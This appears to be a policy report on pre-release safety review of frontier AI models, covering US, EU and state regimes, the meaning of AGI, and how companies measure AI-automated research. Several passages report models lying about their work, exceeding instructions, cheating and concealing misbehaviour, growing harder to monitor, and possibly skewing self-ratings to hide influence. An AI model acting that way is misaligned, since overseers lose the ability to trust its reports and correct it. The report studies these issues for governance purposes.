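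Altman called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. In November OpenAI cited it as an example of holding a model back to meet its safety standards. Both descriptions can be true, because an assistant that lies about its work is both a bad product and a risk. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that OpenAI would shelve a model customers would have liked. OpenAI hopes to train more models from the same base, so anyone reviewing them will want to know what went wrong with this one.

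### What a review before release should contain

Developers already accept the following items in some form in their policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds, for instance, that the policies it compares include both tests meant to elicit a model's full abilities and conditions for halting if protections are inadequate.

1. Capability results for the version that the developer will release, with the elicitation described, because a low score from a weak attempt proves little.
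2. Propensity results, with an estimate of how often the model recognised the tests.
3. Attacks on all the safeguards working together, and a second round after any repair.
4. A plan for who gets which functions, with reasons, since the same ability can help a defender and an attacker.
5. Evidence that the weights are secure, including the results of attempts to steal them.
6. A rehearsed procedure for stopping or withdrawing the model that measures the time people take to notice and decide.

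These items are disputed:

7. Records of training and internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models it has released, and internal use only in some cases where a model might get round oversight. But internal use can expose failures that tests miss, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports of a long-running model. Developers can fairly object to the cost and to handing over trade secrets, but those are reasons to limit who sees the records, not to leave them out.
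8. Total risk as well as added risk, against a baseline that stays fixed from one release to the next. Developers may reply that they cannot answer for dangers other people's models already pose. They can still report the figure, and without it a long series of small increases is easy to miss.
9. A numerical limit on acceptable risk, set before the results come in. A number would make it harder to adjust the standard to suit the model. Nobody can yet estimate the chance of a catastrophe precisely enough to apply such a limit with confidence, so for now a developer should at least write down in advance which results would stop the release.
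10. A written dissent and an outside check on the final judgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to a US government process in which one official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, because no outsider is in a position to catch errors. The same objection applies to a company that writes its own threshold, tests its own model and approves its own release. Whether the outsider should only advise or be able to block the release is the most contested point of all.

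## What governments examine before a release

Developers do not need government approval to release a frontier model in the United States, Britain or the European Union. Officials examine some models before release, but the hazards they look for, the timing, their access and their power over the release vary widely. The table shows the situation in early December 2026, including two American bills that Congress has not passed.

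| Regime | Hazards | When | Access | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Hacking | Up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners | The model, if the developer agrees | None |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Hacking; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Before first release and after substantial changes, for 30 days plus a possible 30 | The model, with information on training, safety tests and release plans | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline |
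| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Any "imminent catastrophic risk" | During development | Audits by licensed assessors | The commerce secretary could suspend development |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Developer's assessment before sale; official tests possible later | The developer's report; the model on request | No approval beforehand, but the European Commission can have a model withdrawn |
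| California's SB 53 | Weapons, serious cyberattacks, loss of control | Public report by the day of release | Documents | None; fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | From 1 January 2027 | Documents | None; fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | Hacking, weapons, weak safeguards, misbehaviour | Before release, by agreement | The model | None |

### The voluntary American system

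Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up tests only for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, uses classified tests to decide when a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". Under the order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a developer may ask whether a model still in development qualifies. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the first outside users.

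Those 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", so in a staged release like Astra's, officials would see the model before the first selected customers did. But the developer can decline to take part, and the order rules out any compulsory licence or permit.

An earlier draft of the order would have invited developers to submit models up to 90 days before public release, and industry representatives objected that this would slow their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign a version on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR considers the final 30-day scheme a workable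 starting point.

The White House announced on 3 August that the testing framework was complete. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, confirms that it covers only cybersecurity and is voluntary for companies. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House did not release the document, the measures it uses or a starting date. There is good reason to keep hacking tests secret, since publishing them could show attackers what defenders fear, but outsiders cannot judge what it means for a model to fall below an unpublished threshold.

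The Federation of American Scientists objects to one official both setting and applying that threshold. It proposes bringing in research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on developers for money. They would check the assessments, but the agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none.

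The government can also pressure developers outside this framework. In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from British testers until American officials had examined them, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. No law required the companies to agree, but Anthropic appears to have done so.

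Export controls give the government firmer power. Earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, describes a June letter from the Commerce Department that required export licences for the Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways round their safeguards. So the government has restricted a release over safeguards it considered too weak, but the law it used covers foreigners' access and was not designed for judging whether a model is safe for Americans to use.

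On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and the government has not explained how it will supervise the companies, América TeVé reports. If an auditor finds that a company has ignored its own safety rules, the accord gives no official the power to act on that finding.

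### Bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act would make review compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, announced it on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York. MeriTalk sets out the procedure:

1. The Commerce Department writes rules for the models the law covers, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA.
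2. Before releasing such a model, or a substantially modified version, the developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans.
3. The NSA has 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government does not finish in time, the developer may release the model anyway.

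The access to training information under the bill goes beyond the executive order and would help with some of the problems of testing only a finished model. But the hazards the bill covers are nearly all forms of misuse. As MeriTalk describes it, the bill does not require the NSA to examine whether a model deceives its users or exceeds its instructions, the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

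The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, focuses more on companies than on individual models. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess developers' practices and how developers respond to the risks they find. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if that development posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying. Unlike a review tied to release, this power could apply to a research model that a company never intended to sell.

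A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, dates from 23 July. According to WLRN, it would require developers to maintain ways of shutting their systems down. According to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, it would let the government itself shut down or restrict risky models. Under either description, the bill would matter most after a release or an accident, because it does not set up a review beforehand.

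None of these bills had become law by 1 December. Gottheimer's was with two House committees. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new members take their seats in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which improves the prospects for regulation, but Trump can veto what they pass.

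### Europe and the American states

European law places the first duty on the developer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Companies that sign the more detailed code of practice agree to assess four hazards: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They also write a report on the model before putting it on the market and share the report with the European Commission's AI Office.

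Officials do not have to approve that report before the release. If they later doubt it, Articles 92 and 93 allow the Commission to run its own evaluation, ask for access to the model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Of the regimes in the table, this one covers the widest set of hazards and gives the clearest power over a released model. That power would work well for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but would come too late for one whose weights have been published.

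California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish its safety framework and, by the time it releases a new frontier model, a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The state does not test the model, and it enforces the law mainly through fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company with OpenAI's revenue could easily afford that, so the law probably works mainly by giving the public and the courts a written promise they can hold the company to.

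New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers. According to Transformer, a bill before the Illinois legislature in April 2026 would have gone further by requiring verification that companies follow their own safety policies. That would address the main weakness of a disclosure law, which is that outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company's staff follow its published policy.

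Congress could override some of these laws. In June the law firm Pillsbury noted a bipartisan draft that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws less strict than its own rules.

### The institutes that do the testing

The American centre, CAISSI, is poorly placed to take on more work. Officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent body, has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report from November, cites two anonymous former government officials as saying that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House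 office.

Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, and with a budget of $10 million it needs both. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders have no way to check while the centre publishes nothing.

Britain's institute has much more money and a stronger publishing record, but it depends on American companies for models to test. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that it did not have Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had given only to organisations in the United States. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model. De Zoete pointed out that the institute had still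 tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Narayan admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology can never assume its access is permanent, The Indian Express reports. But he was very confident that testing would continue after talks with the Americans.

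Losing access to Mythos 5's successor matters because an independent test of that model would have been especially useful. Mythos 5 behaved worse than any other model in the institute's July incident.

### The dispute over mandatory review

Supporters of mandatory review object mainly to developers making the final decision. In April, after the British institute could not confirm that GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards worked, Transformer argued that OpenAI was judging its own work and had no obligation to listen to its testers. It accepted that the model might be perfectly safe, but argued that no developer should be the one to decide.

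Gottheimer argues that private organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His point about clearances is strong for weapons, since an examiner may need secret information to recognise which details in a model's answer are dangerous. It is weaker for deception or disregard of instructions, where Apollo Research and METR have done much of the leading work without access to state secrets.

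Ten House members from both parties cited the Hugging Face attack in a letter described in ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*. They noted that OpenAI had not known about the breach for a week and concluded that voluntary reporting and internal evaluations were not enough. The attack is good evidence for independent oversight, but weaker evidence for Gottheimer's bill, which would not have covered an unreleased research model.

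Safety review of AI models is often compared to car crash testing. The Associated Press points out that government engineers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set safety standards, whereas AI companies largely police themselves. But American car makers certify their own vehicles before sale, and the regulator's main power is to order a recall. The comparison therefore supports public standards and independent tests more than it supports requiring permission for every new model, and it fits the European system better than Gottheimer's.

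Opponents worry first about delay. The length of the delay would depend on when the review started. A 30-day review of Astra that began on 7 August, when OpenAI announced its concern about the model's hacking ability, would have ended on 6 September, only three days after the actual release. With the full extension, it would have ended on 6 October. If the NSA had insisted on waiting for the final version with its safeguards, the delay would have been a month or two. Delay would harm defenders, among others, because they would wait longer for the model's help.

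The number of models makes review harder. If the law had covered Astra, its two sibling models and Claude Opus 5.5, the NSA would have had to run several month-long reviews at once. If the Commerce Department counted too few modifications as "substantial", important changes would go unreviewed, but if it counted too many, the reviews could delay security repairs.

A shortage of skilled testers would also weaken the review. Gottheimer's bill allows release when the government misses its deadline, so if the agency were overstretched, compulsory review would in effect become a waiting period. That rule protects developers from an agency that stalls, but it gives them little reason to make the examiners' work easier. More staff would not solve every problem. Sayash Kapoor, quoted by América TeVé, says there is still no standard way to test how safely agents behave in the real world. Even when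 an agent is just booking a flight, a check of the final result could miss a serious mistake along the way.

Some of the people concerned about political control want more oversight. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argues that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He thinks decisions with such large public consequences should be explained and justified to the public, which a secret verdict from the NSA would not do.

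Officials could also use a review to punish a company. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was in court fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, while the NSA was reportedly using one of its models. Gottheimer's bill would give the same defence establishment some control over the release of Anthropic's future models. Published criteria and outside assessors, which the Federation of American Scientists suggests for the current system, would make abuse easier to spot. A right of appeal would also help, though it would add to the delay.

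Trump's main objection is competition. On the day he called off the May signing, he said he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). When leading developers called for a slowdown in September, he replied that strong regulation would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN. House Speaker Mike Johnson was more cautious and said that AI legislation could not be rushed.

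In April, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the best available, according to Transformer. A 60-day review would take up a third to two thirds of that gap, as measured by publicly available models. But the delay would not grow with each release, because a developer can keep training and using its next model while officials examine the current one. A company would fall further behind only if it needed the income or experience from each release to build the next.

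Gottheimer presents his bill as a way to "win the race the right way", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Chinese developers also face checks. Under rules from 2023, they must pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public, although those rules are largely about politically forbidden content. Sceptics could better argue that an American review could not stop people from downloading a dangerous foreign model. That would limit how much the review could improve safety, but an American model with the same abilities could still do harm.

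## What developers say they aim to build, and whether it should decide what is tested

Governments have mostly told reviewers to look for hacking and weapons capabilities. OpenAI says it is trying to build an AI system that does AI research, a capability that few official lists mention. Reviewers could add a test in response to such an announcement, or dismiss it as publicity. How much weight the announcement deserves depends partly on how hard it would be for the company to take back.

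### What a stated aim is worth

| Kind of statement | Example | What it is evidence of | Cost of dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | OpenAI wants AGI to benefit all of humanity | General direction, and how the company wants others to see it | Low |
| Definition | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | What the company would count as success | Low |
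| Dated target | OpenAI's automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Current plans | Moderate, because everyone can see a missed date |
| Contract term | Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI | What AGI was worth to each party | High, because the other party has to agree |

The mission and the definition in the table both come from OpenAI's 2018 Charter. Other developers describe their aims differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the idea behind Anthropic was to help the world get AI's benefits while reducing the risk from every company's models. He prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. Google DeepMind says it is working towards AGI, which it described in 2025 as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta wanted to build general intelligence. In July 2025 he said he wanted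 to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone.

Zuckerberg's change of phrase had little consequence for Meta, and OpenAI has also reworded its mission easily. In April 2026 Sam Altman published new principles for the company, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as more concerned with the present than the Charter was. An anonymous blog post, Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), counts two mentions of AGI in the new principles, down from twelve in the Charter. It also notes that they omit the Charter's most demanding promise, to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, so it is hard to say whether the promise stands.

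Amodei also makes a demanding promise. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But he doesn't name a test result that would change his mind, so outsiders couldn't tell if Anthropic broke the promise.

Contract terms are more informative because money depends on them. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced that October, it kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and to selling access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, until AGI. An independent panel of experts would check any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. If the panel confirmed the declaration, revenue sharing between the companies would also have ended, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft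 had one to dispute the declaration.

Those terms no longer apply. Willison records that in February 2026 the two companies were still saying their contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. On 27 April they removed the AGI clause, according to iClarified's *Microsoft and OpenAI Revise Partnership, Remove AGI Clause and Exclusivity* (2026). When OpenAI greeted GPT-6 Astra in September with "Welcome to the AGI era", nothing in its agreement with Microsoft depended on whether that was true. Before the clause was removed, the same announcement would have raised the question of why OpenAI was not calling in the panel.

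Statements to investors are also hard to disown, because the law punishes companies that mislead people who buy their shares. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing says that "each version of Claude is used to help build the next" and that this could pose a considerable safety risk, as Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. A company selling shares has reason to make its growth sound impressive but little reason to invent a danger, so this admission is more useful to a safety reviewer than any mission statement.

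### Whether GPT-6 Astra is a general intelligence

Much of the support for OpenAI's claim about an AGI era came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games from the non-profit foundation ARC Prize. Astra scored 62.7% on the games in one setup and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two setups measure different things.

The standard setup compares every developer's model under the same minimal conditions. The model sees everything it needs to solve the game, but it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup, called the Provider Adapter, lets the model use memory features its developer designed, such as a way of compressing a long game into a shorter record. This is closer to how customers use the model, but it makes comparisons between companies harder.

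Memory seems to account for most of the gap. In the standard setup, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it did. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with reasoning switched off. In July, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard setup had understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability in the same way.

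Both scores are legitimate, but many people compared the wrong ones. News reports set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard setup. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. It gives the fair comparison as 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, which is still an enormous improvement.

On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter also needed fewer moves than the typical person who completed the level. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in a comment on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT‑6 Astra*. Yet ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the games, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world is messier. It also thinks a future AGI should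 be able to solve the games in the standard setup, which Astra failed to do.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The same model can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. The Information reported in December 2024 that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had tied AGI to systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit.

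| Definition of AGI | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize: acquires any human skill as efficiently as a person | Human-level efficiency at one set of games, with OpenAI's memory features | Not shown |
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's own agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October | Probably not |
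| Another OpenAI page: "generally smarter than humans" | No agreed test | Open to either answer |
| Google DeepMind: at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks | Depends on which tasks and which people count | Arguable |
| The contract, as reported in 2024: can earn about $100 billion in profit | A sales forecast | Says little about the model's abilities |

A rule that required stricter testing once a model became AGI would therefore be close to useless, because whoever defined AGI would decide which models the rule covered. The label also has little bearing on what Astra can do to other people's computers. OpenAI rated the model Critical for hacking, and that rating would be just as serious if ARC Prize had declared Astra an AGI or if OpenAI had never mentioned the term.

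### Whether the aim makes some hazards foreseeable

A stated aim might still be useful to reviewers even if nobody can say when a company has achieved it. One argument treats the aim as advance notice of particular dangers:

1. A safety review should cover serious hazards that the developer can reasonably foresee.
2. A developer that plans to automate AI research can foresee that its models may speed up AI development beyond people's ability to check it, and may gain influence over the models that come after them.
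3. So its reviews should cover automated AI research and loss of control, and should start well before a model reaches the goal.

Anthropic's warning to its investors makes the second step hard to deny. The danger is that each model helps build a better one, which helps build the next even faster, leaving people less time to study each model. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. If one of the models had a flaw, such as hiding its failures, it could pass the flaw on through the training data or code it wrote.

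The third step needs some support, because a company might never reach its goal. Reviewers have to prepare before they know whether it will, since good tests take a long time to build. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building its hardest hacking test, and Astra solved it the first time the institute used it. OpenAI says in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that it is "making strong progress" towards its AI researcher. If OpenAI meets its target of March 2028, evaluators who want a year to trial a similarly difficult test would need to start building it by about October 2026. A dated target therefore helps reviewers plan, even if the company later misses it.

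IFP, an American think tank, proposes a policy that depends on this kind of foresight. It would require specifying in advance which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and setting a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move people and computing power to other work, such as helping customers use existing models.

A good objection to the whole argument is that a developer's stated aim adds very little to the case for testing. A company that uses its models to build their successors creates the same hazard whether or not it has announced a plan to automate research, and reviewers can see that hazard in how the company works. If the aim created the duty to test, a developer could escape the duty by rewriting its mission, which OpenAI did in April 2026 without changing any of its models.

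The argument holds if reviewers use announced aims only to add hazards to the list, and never remove a hazard because no developer has announced a related aim. Even then the list will be incomplete, because companies also cause harm unintentionally. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, was not part of any plan OpenAI had announced.

### Whether anyone can test a system meant to do everything

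Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres draw a much more radical conclusion from the same aim. In a 2024 paper on the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI, they argue that engineers can test a system built for a particular job, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To test whether a system is safe, engineers need to know what it is for and the conditions in which it will operate.
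2. A system meant to do everything has no particular use and no fixed conditions.
3. So nobody can test whether it is safe.

In 2023 Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, made the first step more precise by proposing to borrow the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. A carmaker might state that its car can drive itself only on motorways, in daylight, in dry weather and below a certain speed. Engineers then test the car in those conditions, and it has to hand control back to the driver when it leaves them. Without such limits, the car might also drive itself through a snowy village, and a test on a sunny motorway would not show whether it could do that safely.

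The difficulty is serious for a general model. Suppose people use it for 20 kinds of work, with 10 sets of tools, at 5 levels of permission, and that there are 3 kinds of user. That makes 3,000 combinations. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure for each combination, or 900,000 runs in total. OpenAI's replay of old work, one of the largest tests of Astra's behaviour, used 54,218 tasks. Spread evenly, that would be about 18 runs for each combination, and even if all 18 succeeded, the failure rate could still be about 15%. Real users would also think of combinations that no tester had considered.

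Capability tests avoid part of the problem because they start from a harm instead of a use. Testers can check whether a chatbot will help design a pathogen without knowing every reason someone might open it. This approach works less well for accidents, because the same action can be harmless in one office and disastrous in another.

Developers can also narrow the claim they test. A safety case, for example, can cover only certain customers, tools and harms. Such a claim is still hard to prove, but evidence can count for or against it. Khlaaf's proposal is consistent with this approach, since it asks developers to define the conditions rather than give up on testing.

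The argument makes a developer's marketing relevant to a safety review, though it does not show that general models are impossible to test for safety. A company that tells customers its model can do any kind of work has chosen very wide operating conditions. It should either provide evidence that covers those conditions or tell customers which uses it has not tested. Gebru and Torres go further and argue that researchers should build systems for defined tasks. That conclusion also requires the premise that nobody should build what they cannot fully test. People who accept general-purpose computers already reject that premise in some cases, although a computer does not decide by itself to attack a stranger's server, as an AI model might.

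In a 2025 position paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a similar recommendation because of concerns about research. They argue that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their guiding goal. They think this goal creates an illusion of agreement among people who mean different things by "AGI", as the dispute over Astra illustrates. They also think aiming for generality lets researchers put off deciding what a system should be able to do, and for whom. They would prefer many specific goals, with more people involved in choosing them.

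Specific goals would help reviewers. If a developer said it was building a tool that finds flaws in browsers for the people who maintain them, a reviewer could check whether the tool does that and whether anyone else can get access to it. But specific goals would not remove the need for the other tests. A model that is good at writing and repairing software will probably also be good at attacking it, even if its developer only wanted a programming assistant.

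### Whether reviewers should look only at the model

Engineers who are tired of arguments about AGI may prefer to ignore announcements completely. Their case is simple:

1. The harm a model does depends on what it can do, what it tends to do, and how people use it.
2. An announcement changes none of these.
3. So reviewers should ignore announcements.

If the choice of tests doesn't depend on developers' stated aims, developers can't get an easier review by playing down those aims. This also protects ambitious companies from a harder review than their models warrant.

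The second step is the weak point because it holds better for a finished model than for the company that made it. A company's aims guide which abilities it trains for next and how it uses the model internally. Anthropic, for instance, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Testing only the model Anthropic sells would not show how the company supervises these agents. If a review covers internal use, as the Hugging Face incident suggests it should, the company's plans are part of the evidence.

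A hypothetical case distinguishes the three arguments. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have identical models with identical safeguards. Alder announces that it is building AGI, while Birch says that it makes office software and that AGI is a fantasy.

| What differs between the companies | Tests of the model | Questions for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Only the announcements | The same | Ask Alder about its plans, and check that Birch has none |
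| Alder also uses thousands of copies to build its next model | The same | Alder has to show how it supervises them |
| Both companies do so, but only Alder admits it | The same | The same |
| Birch offers its model only inside a spreadsheet program, with a few fixed tools | Birch's can concentrate on the spreadsheet program | Birch has to show that users cannot get round the limits |

If only the developers' announcements differ, the people who would ignore them are right as far as the models are concerned. Any hacking or deception test that makes sense for Alder's model also makes sense for Birch's, and the results should count equally. The argument from foreseeable hazards leads to the same conclusion, because once Alder has said publicly that models like this might automate research, Birch can't claim that the possibility never occurred to it.

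The third row is the most dangerous for a reviewer, because a review based on what companies say would be easier on Birch even though it does the same risky work as Alder. Asking both companies for records of how they use their models internally would avoid this. Alder's openness would make the reviewer's job easier, so it would be perverse to make Alder pass extra tests that Birch did not have to.

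The argument about untestable systems makes a difference only in the last row. Selling Birch's model only inside a spreadsheet program gives it a particular use, which saying that AGI is a fantasy does not. Birch could then make a narrow claim and test it thoroughly, as long as its own staff don't use the unrestricted model for other things.

A developer's stated aim should not decide which tests its model has to pass, but it is a good reason to ask what the company plans to do with its models and to start developing tests early for the abilities it is trying to create.

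### How companies now assess automated AI research

In CORE-Bench, a test of AI research ability, a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. But reproducing someone else's results is only a first step towards original work. Anthropic argues that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside the companies.

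METR's judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol shows what an outsider can conclude mainly by examining a model. METR concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, because it did not seem far ahead of the best existing models. This reasoning holds only if none of those models could automate research either. That was a reasonable assumption in June 2026 but will become less safe as the leading models improve.

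METR also considered loss of control. Sol cheated and concealed its misbehaviour, but clumsily enough that OpenAI noticed and reported some of it. METR took this to suggest that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a later model that appeared better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Ordinary testing before release could not rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems. Astra fits that description closely, since it respected limits better than Sol in OpenAI's tests and was harder to monitor.

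Anthropic instead measures AI's part in the company's work. Its R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At level 3, it does large parts of the task under close human direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use without anyone's help.

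IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks, drawn from internal records and Slack messages from July and sorted into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

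Anthropic's models rated work by models from their own family, which is an obvious weakness. They might overrate that work, or underrate it to hide their influence. People could check a random sample of the ratings, and outside researchers could repeat the process with another company's model.

Even with perfect ratings, the 26% would measure the share of tasks Claude does, not how much faster research has become. If that share matches the share of working time, and Claude does its 26% instantly while the other 74% takes as long as before, the whole job goes only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). For the work to go twice as fast, people would also have to do the remaining 74% about one and a half times as quickly (0.74 / 0.5 = 1.48). This is possible because Claude also assists with most of that work, but the index does not measure how much faster people do it.

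One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to estimate that pace. Their main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. They compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and since October 2025.

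According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR settled on about twice the old rate for well-defined tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Such tasks are easy to check, so the index may exaggerate the improvement in ordinary research.

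Other measures from Anthropic give far more dramatic figures.

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code contributed per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Over 45 times |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity with AI, compared with working without it | About 12 times |
| Rise in test scores, compared with the rate before October 2025 | 1.9 times |

These figures are consistent with one another, because writing code faster helps only until something else holds the work up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR regarded the staff estimates as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly in informal polls. A reviewer who relied on either of the first two measures would have thought Anthropic had passed a twofold threshold long ago.

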